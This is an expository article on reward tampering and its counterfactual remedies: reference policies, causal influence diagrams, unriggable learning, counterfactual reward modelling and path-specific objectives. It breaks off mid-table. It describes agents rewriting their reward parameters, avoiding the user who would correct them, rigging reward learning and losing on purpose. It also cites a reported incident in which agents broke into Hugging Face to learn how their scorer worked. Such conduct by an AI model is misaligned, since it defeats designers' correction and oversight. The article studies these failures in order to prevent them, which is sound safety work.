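# Reference policies as the standard for telling legitimate reward influence from reward tampering

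## Reward tampering and why it needs a point of comparison

Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by an artificial agent on the process that produces its reward. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and learns to make their sum as large as possible. Designers use the reward to convey a task, but an agent that can alter the process producing the reward may learn that doing so yields more reward than doing the task.

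Some influence on the reward process is welcome. A cleaning robot that reports the scratches it has left on a floor may lead its owner to revise its goals, and few owners would prefer a robot that said nothing so that its goals stayed the same. An account of tampering has to distinguish such honest reports from the interference that designers fear. One family of proposals does this by comparing the actual reward process with what it would have been had the agent followed a reference policy, a way of behaving that the designers fix in advance. The problem is practical. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, suggests that when OpenAI agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, they did so mainly to find out how their automated scorer worked.

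### The reward process

The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in state $S_t$ and the agent picks an action $A_t$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. The model treats that function as fixed. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) points out that this assumption can fail in a real system, because a physical device computes the reward, and that device is part of the world in which the agent acts.

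*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest treatment of what follows from this. The reward process it describes includes an implemented reward function, usually a computer program, the sensors that feed it information about the environment, and often a channel through which a user can update the function. The paper distinguishes the implemented function from the intended reward function, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind. If $\Theta_t$ denotes the parameters of the implemented function at time $t$ and $\Theta_*$ those of the intended one, the observed reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ and the intended reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. A standard agent maximises the sum of the observed rewards, regardless of the intended ones.

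If a designer writes a poor reward function, an agent can collect unintended reward from it without touching the reward process. This is gaming the function, whereas tampering acts on the process itself. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. A self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived tampers with the input to the reward function rather than the function itself. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the function and tampering with its input as separate problems, and they include comparison with a reference policy among their remedies for tampering with the function.

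Under their definition, an agent tampers with the function when it influences the implemented function by causing some of the conditions the designers assumed to fail. The designers assume these conditions explicitly or tacitly, and hope that under them the implemented function will match the intended one, immediately or eventually. Typically, the conditions are that the agent does not change the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the function. The definition leaves room for legitimate influence, meaning an effect on the reward process that the designers mean to allow. It also allows for a function that starts out wrong, as long as the expected corrections can reach it.

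### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definition with a gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The board holds one diamond and two rocks, which the agent pushes by walking into them, and a goal area to push them into. The intended task is to gather diamonds. The implemented reward function is also on the board, in the form of two tiles that stand for its parameters, and the reward at each step is

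$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each parameter is either −1 or +1 and flips when the agent stands on its tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the parameters take their intended values, −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. They start with the opposite values, so the implemented function wrongly rewards rocks. It would come to match the intended function if the agent neither walked around the user nor visited the parameter tiles.

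An optimal standard agent breaks them by setting both parameters to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds, because this gives the highest reward. Under the starting function, the best arrangement is two rocks in the goal area and no diamond, for a reward of 2 per step. After a visit to the user, the best arrangement is the diamond alone, for a reward of 1. With both parameters at +1, all three objects together give a reward of 3, though the same arrangement would get −1 under the intended function.

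Trained agents do find such exploits, at least when they are easy to reach. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes an experiment in a related gridworld, where the agent can change the reward function by pushing words around the board. The initial function correctly rewards diamonds, but a standard agent soon learned to move the reward word so that it was rewarded for rocks instead. It earned high reward but did badly at collecting diamonds. The experiment was small, and the researchers acknowledged that in most environments of that time, no existing agent could do anything similar. It does confirm that ordinary training can lead to tampering without special encouragement.

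An ordinary Markov decision process alone is not enough to establish that this agent tampered with its reward. The state can include the two parameters along with the positions of the rocks and the diamond. The reward is then a fixed function of this larger state, stepping on a parameter tile is a move like any other, and the agent has played optimally. Everitt and colleagues conclude that tampering depends on an added interpretation, in which somebody specifies that these tiles are the reward function and that the designers expect the agent not to avoid the user. Their enlarged model adds both by giving the intended and implemented parameters their own variables and representing the designers' expectations as a subset of all state-action pairs.

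### Causal influence diagrams and incentives

Once the reward parameters have their own variables, one can trace the routes by which an action affects the reward. A causal influence diagram is a graph that shows these routes. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the quantities it maximises and circles all other variables. Solid arrows show causal influence, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Dotted arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides.

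In the diagram for the gridworld, the first action $A_1$ has an arrow to the next state $S_2$, because the agent moves and pushes objects, and another to the next reward parameters $\Theta_2$, because where the agent steps can change them. Both $S_2$ and $\Theta_2$ have arrows to the reward $R_2$. The designers want the agent to earn its reward along $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, by putting the right objects in the goal area. They worry that it will instead use the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, by changing the reward parameters.

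The do-operation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, gives the diagram's arrows an exact meaning. The diagram represents a set of functions, one for each variable. Each function computes its variable from the variables with arrows into it and a random term of its own. The operation $do(X=x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other functions unchanged. For example, if an onlooker sees that the gridworld's parameters have their intended values, that is evidence that the agent has visited the user. But if a technician sets the parameters to those values by hand, as $do(\Theta_t=\Theta_*)$ describes, the values give no information about where the agent has been, although they still affect the reward.

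A counterfactual is more specific, because it concerns one particular run of events. Suppose that in a gridworld the user is attentive at random half the time and corrects the parameters only when attentive. The agent walks around the user, and a camera shows that the user was attentive at that moment. To work out what the parameters would have been if the agent had gone to the user, we change only the agent's action and keep the random terms as they were on this run, including the user's attentiveness. The user would certainly have corrected the parameters. If we asked about visits in general, without the camera's evidence, the answer would be that a correction follows half the time.

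These ingredients make it possible to define when an agent stands to gain by controlling something. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an instrumental control incentive. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the total reward, $d$ an alternative decision and $X_d$ the value that the variable $X$ would have taken under $d$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

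$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D],$$

where $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides. On the left, $X$ behaves as though the agent had chosen $d$, while every other effect of the agent's decision stays as it was. If the expected reward differs, the agent's influence on $X$ matters to its reward.

The definition covers a single decision, so applying it to the gridworld means treating the choice of a whole plan as that decision. One plan flips the diamond parameter to +1 and then pushes all three objects into the goal area, for a final reward of 3 per step. With the same arrangement of objects, but with the parameter values that would have held if the agent had avoided both the tiles and the user, the reward would be 2 − 1 = 1 per step. The difference between 3 and 1 comes entirely from the agent's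 control over its reward function.

This calculation is often unnecessary. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a reward. The later parameters $\Theta_2$ lie on such a path. The agent would also benefit from different starting parameters $\Theta_1$, but these are set before it acts, so no such path runs through them.

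If the diagram has no such path, the agent cannot have the incentive, whatever numerical values the model takes. If there is a path, the incentive is possible but may be absent, for example when the implemented function already gives the highest reward in every state. The diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. An agent may also flip a parameter by accident on its way to a rock, without any incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues' use of "incentive" requires only that treating the system as a reward maximiser predicts its behaviour well, not that the system has desires.

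### Why a change to the reward function is the wrong test

Reward tampering cannot be defined simply as the agent changing its reward function, because in the gridworld a visit to the user changes the function too. The visit flips both parameters, and its influence follows the same path as tampering, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The graphical test cannot be used to distinguish the two, since it shows only that some influence can flow along that path. A designer who blocked every route from the agent's actions to the parameters would prevent the legitimate correction as well as the tampering.

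Checking the result does no better. The table follows four routes through the gridworld, using the rules above.

| What the agent does | Rock and diamond parameters afterwards | Has the function changed? | Does it match the intended one? | Do the conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, avoids the parameter tiles | −1, +1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the user and the parameter tiles | +1, −1 | No | No | No |
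| Avoids the user, steps once on the diamond tile | +1, +1 | Yes | No | No |
| Avoids the user, steps once on each parameter tile | −1, +1 | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent that steps once on each tile ends up with the reward function the designers wanted, but under the definition it has still tampered. This strictness is reasonable because nothing about the tiles leads the agent to the right combination, and an agent free to set its own parameters can earn more by choosing a wrong one. Outside a gridworld, the designers usually cannot check whether the implemented function matches the intended one. They rely on feedback and updates because they could not write the intended function down.

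The detour around the user is harder to classify. The agent changes no parameters, but it keeps a mistaken reward function in place by avoiding the user, who would have corrected it, and Everitt and colleagues count preventing an update as a form of tampering. The agent has influenced the function only in the sense that the function would have been different had the agent gone the other way, so calling the detour tampering means comparing it with some other course of action. In the gridworld, the two listed conditions indicate which one. A condition such as "the agent does not manipulate the user" is far harder to turn into a list of permitted states and actions, and without such a list the choice of comparison is left open.

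A reference policy settles that choice. It is a fixed policy whose consequences serve as the standard, and the reference world is what would have happened under that policy. For the gridworld, Everitt and colleagues choose a policy that goes to the user and stays there, so in the reference world the parameters end at −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. Visiting the user matches that standard, but taking the detour or stepping once on the diamond tile does not. The standard does not match their definition perfectly, because an agent that flips both parameters itself also ends up with the reference values, so comparing only the resulting functions would not detect the tampering. What an agent can gain by tampering depends on how its objective uses the comparison. If the objective scores actual events with the counterfactual reward function, which is the implemented function as it would have been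 in the reference world, stepping on the tiles earns the agent nothing. Alternatively, the designers may treat the reward process as a delicate state, one that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation, and exclude from the objective whatever the agent gains through its influence on that process.

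## Rewards taken from what a safe policy would have produced

Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent may have to work out what the envelope contains, but it cannot change the contents. If they tell it to maximise the reward function that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write one itself that is easy to satisfy. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) add a further instruction, to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what people would have written otherwise. Here the reference policy is inaction, and the contents of the imagined envelope are the counterfactual reward function.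 People have an hour to make up their minds, which the envelope sealed an hour ago did not allow, but they do so in the reference world.

The idea developed over several years. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people could write down their values and hide them in an envelope for a machine to work out, which Everitt and colleagues compare with the counterfactual proposal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, described how an agent that learns values from people while acting on the values it already has gains a motive to manipulate the learning. He sketched the counterfactual remedy in an online post in June 2017. Later that year, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, gave it a formal definition and a worked example.

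In the example, a robot at the entrance to a concert venue can give an attendee a wristband marked "18 AND OVER", refuse one, or check the attendee's ID first. Human staff recheck one attendee in a hundred. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns reward for serving people who wear wristbands. A robot that maximises the combined reward gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore replace the condition "the attendee has a wristband" with "the attendee would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". A robot that always checks ID gives wristbands only to adults, so the new condition depends on whether the attendee is an adult, which the robot cannot change. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks to exactly those attendees it believes are adults.

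The robot never has to follow the reference policy, which is to check everybody. That would be a poor way to run the entrance, because part of the robot's job is not to bother people, but it yields a good standard. To calculate the new condition, the robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from its observations how the episode probably began, then works forward from there under the reference policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that the robot's actions cannot change the expected answer.

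### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

That result still leaves room for manipulation, and Armstrong, Leike and colleagues define two properties to show why. In their running example, a child will adopt the career recommended by whichever parent it asks first. The child can earn 10 with the banker's reward function, $R_B$, but only 1 with the doctor's, $R_D$.

Write $h_n$ for a complete history, the full sequence of $n$ actions and observations, and $\mu$ for an environment, which fixes how likely each observation is after each action. In the career example, an environment is a pair of answers, one from each parent. The learner does not know which environment it is in and starts from prior probabilities $\xi$. Its learning process $\rho$ assigns to each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions, $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule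 $\eta$, which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, satisfies

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

for every reward function and every history. The history appears on the right only as evidence about the environment. If the parents always agree, the child's process meets this definition, because their shared opinion is a fact about the world and asking either parent reveals it.

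Unriggability is a weaker property, and concerns only averages. Let $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ be the probability-weighted average of the reward functions after history $h_n$. The process is unriggable if, from any point $h_m$ in the episode, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

takes the same value for every policy $\pi$. Suppose that the parents' answers are independent and that each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor. The child has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because in the environment where the mother says banker and the father says doctor, the child's choice of parent decides the career.

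A child who knows that it is in that environment has a riggable process and picks its career by choosing which parent to ask. If asking the mother takes an extra 1 off the reward under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because it then gets a total of 9, while asking the father would leave it with the doctor's reward of 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a guaranteed sacrifice of this kind, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions produces one.

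Their chess example shows why unriggability is not enough. A coin flip decides which side the agent plays. On heads it plays white, with a reward function that gives 1 if and only if white wins. On tails it plays black, with a reward function that gives 1 unless white wins. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. The swap changes which reward function goes with which side, but each function still has a probability of one half, so the average is unchanged and the process is unriggable. After a swap, the agent does best when its own side loses. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so a reward maximiser swaps and plays to lose. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier online post, gives a simpler example in which an agent tosses a coin for its own reward function instead of waiting for a person who was equally likely to choose either.

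In a comment on Armstrong's (2020) post *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey guessed that unriggability is like requiring no effect on the reward function on average, while uninfluenceability is like requiring no effect in any individual case. The chess swap fits this description because it changes the reward function on every flip, but the changes cancel out on average.

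Uninfluenceability excludes the swap, since no rule $\eta$ can assign both reward functions to heads, but it does not guarantee a sensible reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, usually over a larger set of environments. The counterpart has the same expected reward function after every history, and so the same optimal behaviour. For the child with four equally likely environments, it assigns $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ when both parents say banker, $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ when both say doctor, and an even mixture when they disagree. Once the mother has said banker, the two remaining environments average to exactly $R_B$, as in the original process. But someone seeking career advice would not choose a rule that penalises medicine because both parents favour banking. By the same theorem, there is an uninfluenceable process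 under which the chess player still swaps and loses. Designers therefore have to choose which facts the reward function depends on, and using a reference policy is one way to do so.

### The counterfactual construction

Given any learning process $\rho$ and any reference policy $\pi$, Armstrong and colleagues define a new rule $\eta_\pi$:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho).$$

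The left-hand side is the probability that the new rule assigns to reward function $R$ in environment $\mu$. The right-hand side sums over all complete histories $h_n$. The factor $P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)$ is the probability that a history would occur if the reference policy chose every action in that environment, and $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$ is the probability that the original learning process would assign to $R$ after that history. The policy the agent actually follows does not appear in the formula.

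Since the agent does not know $\mu$, it averages these probabilities over the environments consistent with its actual history, as in the definition of uninfluenceability. Suppose the reference policy asks the mother, and all four pairs of answers are equally likely. The agent instead asks the father, who says doctor. The original process would now settle on medicine. Under the counterfactual process, both careers remain equally likely because the father's answer carries no information about the mother's. If the parents always agreed, his answer would reveal hers, and the counterfactual process would also settle on medicine.

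Even if the original learning process is highly riggable, the result is not compromised, because the construction applies that process only to histories that the reference policy would produce. This protects the reward function from the agent's influence, but it does not fix a process that learns the wrong reward function from honest feedback.

### The career-advice gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues compared the original and counterfactual processes in a four-by-three gridworld. The father is one square west of the agent's starting square, and the mother is two squares east. Money is one square to the north, and a stethoscope is one square to the south. $R_B$ gives 10 for reaching the money, $R_D$ gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per turn. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

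The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent whose square it enters, and until then the two reward functions are weighted equally. The counterfactual agent's reference policy is to move east three times, which would lead to the mother and then into the wall, so its reward function is determined by what the mother would say. The researchers treat this as the correct reward function for both agents.

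Each agent can be in any of twelve squares with any of three beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided), which makes 36 states. The researchers trained both agents by Q-learning, which estimates from repeated trials how much reward each action in each state leads to. Episodes lasted at most ten steps, and the exploration rate (how often an agent tries a random action) was 0.1. They ran the training 1,000 times for each setup. The table gives the optimal policies for four priors, with their expected scores on the correct reward function.

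| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Score | Counterfactual agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father and acts on his answer | 2.45 | Asks the mother and acts on her answer | 5.0 |
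| Always the same, banker or doctor equally likely | Asks the father and acts on his answer | 5.2 | Asks the father and acts on his answer | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say banker, both agents can predict her answer. The counterfactual agent needs only that prediction, so it goes one square north for a reward of 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent's reward function becomes $R_B$ only if it hears her answer. It walks two squares to reach her, two squares back and one north, which lowers its reward by 0.5 and gives it no information. Going straight north would have scored higher under both reward functions, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty, which riggable processes permit.

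When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent expects a higher score if it never asks. While it remains undecided, it values the money at half of 10, which leaves 4.9 after the penalty for one move. If it asked the nearer parent, its reward function would become $R_D$ and it could score at most 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. It therefore takes the money and scores −0.1 on the reward function that either parent would have given it. The counterfactual agent cannot gain by avoiding the question, because what the mother would say determines its reward whether or not it asks her. It goes south and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

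When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, neither parent is more likely to answer "banker", so the standard agent asks the father, who is nearer. Asking him and walking to the right object takes three moves, and the agent expects an average reward of (9.7 + 0.7)/2 = 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the agent fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3 on the correct reward function. Its average on that function is therefore (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent asks the mother instead, which takes five moves in all, and averages (9.5 + 0.5)/2 = 5.0.

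If the parents always agree, the father's answer reveals the mother's. The two learning processes then coincide, and both agents avoid the longer walk.

The scoring favours the counterfactual agent because it treats that agent's own reward function as the correct one. A reference policy that went to the father would have made his answers correct instead. Some of the standard agent's failures do not depend on the choice of reference policy. Its detour to the mother is wasteful under either reward function, and when both parents would say doctor, taking the money is unjustified whichever parent the reference policy asks. The experiment also gives the counterfactual agent the right rule for each prior, so it does not test whether an agent could work out on its own what the mother would have said.

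### Scoring the actual world with simulated feedback

Everitt and colleagues adapt the idea to an agent that learns from feedback about what the user wants. Armstrong compares the two frameworks and finds that they match closely. He finds that the environment $\mu$ in his framework corresponds to the environment and the user's reward parameters together in theirs. The 2019 version of their paper sets out an algorithm, counterfactual reward modelling, for a rocks-and-diamonds gridworld with two advisers. The two advisers are an expert, who reports the user's wishes truthfully, and a fool, who gives feedback in favour of both rocks and diamonds. A reward model, $RM$, takes feedback at face value and converts it into reward parameters.

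The algorithm needs a causal model of the environment and a reference policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, that the designers know to be safe. For example, they might train one in an isolated simulation until it is reasonably competent but still below human level. The agent evaluates a candidate policy $\pi$ at time $t$ in an episode of $m$ steps as follows.

1. It predicts the actual future. From the states and feedback so far, the model predicts the states $S_{t+1:m}$ and the feedback $D_{t+1:m}$ that $\pi$ would lead to.
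2. It infers the user's parameters $\Theta_*$ from the full sequences of states $S_{1:m}$ and feedback $D_{1:m}$, both observed and predicted.
3. It uses this knowledge to simulate the feedback $\tilde D_{1:m}$ that it would have received if $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ had chosen the actions instead.
4. It fits the reward model to the simulated feedback, which gives the parameters $\tilde\Theta_*=RM(\tilde D_{1:m})$.
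5. It scores the predicted actual states with those parameters, as $\sum_{i=1}^{m}R(S_i;\tilde\Theta_*)$.

The agent prefers candidate policies with higher scores. It uses the feedback that a candidate policy would provoke only as evidence about the user and the environment, and never gives that feedback directly to the reward model. In the gridworld, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ stays in the left half of the board, where it can reach only the expert. An agent that has explored the whole board knows what feedback the fool would give, but it scores every candidate policy with parameters based on the expert's feedback.

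Everitt and colleagues also give a smaller numerical example. The user wants diamonds, the expert has already told the agent so, and the agent has two actions left. An attempt to collect a rock always succeeds, but an attempt to collect a diamond succeeds only a quarter of the time. At each step, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it has just collected what the latest feedback recommends. A standard agent that tries for diamonds twice gets 0.5 on average. If it consults the fool, who in this version always recommends rocks, and then collects a rock, it gets 1, so it consults the fool. If $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ never visits the fool, the counterfactual agent gives that plan a score of 0 and tries for diamonds instead.

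A twin network, a causal influence diagram that contains both the actual world and the reference world, shows why this works. In the actual half, the agent's actions affect the states $S_t$ and the feedback $D_t$. The reference half repeats these variables with tildes, but its actions come from $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. The halves share the initial state and the user's parameters $\Theta_*$, so events in one carry information about the other. Each reward depends on the actual states and the feedback from the reference world, and no arrow runs from the agent's actions into the reference world. The actual feedback can affect a reward only by informing the agent's later actions.

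The 2021 version of the paper uses the same diagram for the implemented reward function. The reward at each step becomes $R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$, where $\tilde\Theta_t$ denotes the parameters the function would have had under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. In the gridworld with the user tile, an agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict these parameters without visiting the tile, and it collects the diamond whatever the actual parameters are.

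The two groups treat chance differently. Everitt and colleagues use Pearl's counterfactuals. In the earlier example of the user who is attentive half the time, these carry the attentiveness that the camera recorded over to the reference world, so the correction is certain there. The formula for $\eta_\pi$ averages over chance events within an environment, so it gives the correction a probability of one half unless the designers count the user's attentiveness as part of $\mu$.

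### The incentive to gather information

The 2021 paper claims less than that a counterfactual agent will behave well. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its implemented reward function is to make that function more informative about its counterfactual counterpart. They derive this from the arrows that the twin network lacks, and so the claim rests on the assumptions that justify leaving those arrows out:

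- The implemented reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it affects the environment only through the agent's actions. Without this, an agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The function carries no information about how states change. Without this, an agent might alter it to learn something useful from the user's reaction.
- The reward for a time step depends on the state at that step and not on the actual parameters of the implemented function. Without this, a reward function could directly favour one setting of those parameters over another.

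Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings may not fully satisfy these assumptions. The agent also has to predict the reference world well, since it will pursue whatever reward function it predicts, even if the prediction is wrong.

An incentive to learn what the user would have wanted is often welcome. Because the agent's objective stays the same throughout, it has reason to keep the user able to give feedback and to hesitate before building other agents around its current guess. Counterfactual reward modelling also eases a problem for agents that infer the intended reward function directly from all the feedback they receive. Such an agent needs a correct account of how feedback relates to the user's wishes in every situation, including those where somebody has tampered with the feedback. If its designers give an expert and a fool equal credibility, it may consult both and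 average their answers. Counterfactual reward modelling can use a much simpler reward model because its feedback is what a safe policy would have produced. Some of the difficulty remains, since the agent must still infer the user's parameters as an intermediate step.

The same incentive can lead to harm. Everitt and colleagues worry that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to find out more about their preferences. Coercion helps the agent only if it reveals what the user would have said in the reference world, so a false answer given under pressure is useless to it, but a true one is as useful as if the user had volunteered it. Uninfluenceability does not prevent this, because it stops the agent from steering which reward function it infers but not from speeding up the inference by undesirable means.

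The strength of the incentive depends on how much reward is at stake. In the career gridworld with four equally likely pairs of answers, the counterfactual agent expects a reward of 5.0 if it asks the mother and 4.9 if it takes the money without asking. One more square each way would have added two moves to the round trip and made not asking the better choice. When more reward depends on the answer, the agent will give up more reward to get it. It gives no weight to harms that the counterfactual reward function leaves out, such as the user's distress.

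Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". With a reference policy they can settle less, because people can keep changing their minds in the reference world, but the agent may ignore a correction they make only in the actual world.

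## Path-specific objectives

A counterfactual reward function removes an agent's incentive to control the process that computes its reward. Designers may also want to remove incentives to control other parts of the world. For example, a system that recommends articles may get more clicks by making its users' tastes predictable than by catering to the tastes they already have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the approach to such cases by having the agent count only the effects of an action that reach the reward along permitted causal paths.

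### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state at each time step into a robust part, $S_t$, and a delicate part, $Z_t$. A part of the state is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily harm it. Designers can reward the robust part in the usual way. For example, the designers of a recommender system may know exactly what price to put on the bandwidth its recommendations use, without knowing which political views a user ought to hold.

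There are five reasons why a part of the state might be subtle:

- Its possible values may have no proper ranking, or it may be wrong to write one down, as with people's beliefs.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not be able to describe it reliably.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the ranking. If $Z$ is the device that computes the reward, an altered device may no longer penalise the alteration.
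- The law may forbid the reward. Deliberately moving the price of an asset can count as market manipulation.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate. For example, $Z$ might be a measure of the agent's performance that another agent relies on.

Reward tampering is the case where the ranking cannot be enforced. In all five cases, leaving $Z$ out of the reward function is not enough. For example, if a site earns reward for returning users, and users' tastes affect who returns, the site can still gain by changing those tastes.

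Removing the incentive guards against deliberate harm, but an agent can also do harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability, which holds when behaviour not aimed at changing the delicate state is unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives use as a mallet. A website that makes users type a project's name before deleting it is also stable but manipulable, because the extra step prevents accidental deletion but does not stop an attacker.

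Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hold them under pressure from many directions. They suggest that a reward function may also be fairly stable if engineers can isolate it, but they prove neither claim. For any manipulable state, some behaviour would damage it, so its stability depends on how an agent is likely to behave and has to be judged from experience.

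Path-specific objectives are meant to produce an agent that does not use the delicate state as a means to an end. An agent that tried to hold the state constant, by contrast, would have a reason to interfere when people changed their minds on their own.

### Pearl's path-specific effect

Pearl defined path-specific effects in 2001. They measure how much a change in one variable would alter another if the change could travel along some causal paths but not others. Suppose the clicks a site receives equal the quality of its service multiplied by the strength of its users' interest, and quality and interest both start at 1. A new way of recommending articles raises quality to 2 and interest to 3, so clicks rise from 1 to 6, a total effect of 5. To find the effect through quality alone, we let quality rise to 2 but keep interest at 1, its value without the change. Clicks then rise to 2, an effect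 of 1. The effect through interest alone is 2. These two effects add up to 3 rather than 5 because the remaining gain of 2 requires both quality and interest to rise.

In symbols, let $G$ be the causal diagram of a model $M$, and let $G'$ be the diagram left after we delete the arrows we want to exclude. As before, a function $f_i$ computes each variable $V_i$ from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and the random terms $\epsilon$. We split the parents into $\mathrm{PA}_i(G')$, whose arrows into $V_i$ remain, and $\mathrm{PA}_i(\tilde G')$, whose arrows we have deleted. To compare the value $x$ of a variable $X$ with a default value $\bar x$, we replace each function by

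$$\bar f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i,\epsilon;G')=f_i\big(\mathrm{pa}_i(G'),\,\overline{\mathrm{pa}}_i(\tilde G'),\,\epsilon\big).$$

The bar over the second group of parents means that they take the values they would have had under $do(X=\bar x)$ in the original model, with the same random terms. The path-specific effect on an outcome $Y$ is the total effect in this modified model:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{G'}(x,\bar x;Y,\epsilon)_M=\mathrm{TE}(x,\bar x;Y,\epsilon)_{\bar M_{G'}}.$$

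Here $\mathrm{TE}$ is the value of $Y$ under $x$ minus its value under $\bar x$. In the example, deleting the arrow from the new method to users' interest keeps interest at 1, which gives $2\times1-1\times1=1$.

### The objective

For an agent, $X$ is the current action $A_t$, $Y$ is the total reward $\mathcal U$, and $\bar x$ is a default action $\bar a$. Farquhar and colleagues treat the current action as the only decision and take later actions from the policy $\pi$ that the agent currently expects to follow. From the current step onwards, they delete every arrow into $Z$ from an action or from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state must also be deleted because the action could otherwise affect the delicate state through it. The arrows out of $Z$ remain, so the delicate state can still affect the robust state and the reward.

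The path-specific objective is the effect of a candidate action $a$ along what is left of the diagram. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, it equals

$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\mathbf Z_{\bar a},a}(\epsilon).$$

This is the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$, while the delicate state takes the values it would have had after the default action. The constant is the reward for the default action. It is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one scores highest.

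If the delicate state $Z$ consists of the parameters of the implemented reward function, and these affect only the reward, the objective applies a counterfactual reward function to the actual robust states. When $Z$ also affects how the robust state develops, the agent evaluates a future that may never occur, because its action may change $Z$ while the objective is computed with $Z$ following the default.

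No candidate action can change $\mathbf Z_{\bar a}$, so the agent gains nothing under this objective by controlling the delicate state. The edited diagram has no directed path from $A_t$ to $Z$, so it admits no instrumental control incentive on $Z$, by the graphical theorem of Everitt and colleagues. They left a criterion for path-specific effects to later work. But the agent acts in the real environment, where the deleted arrows still exist. It may change the delicate state, perhaps systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else, so the method needs stability.

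### Filling in the delicate state

To calculate the objective, designers need an estimate $\bar z$ of the delicate state's value $n$ steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one.

| Method | Value given to $Z_{t+n}$ |
|---|---|
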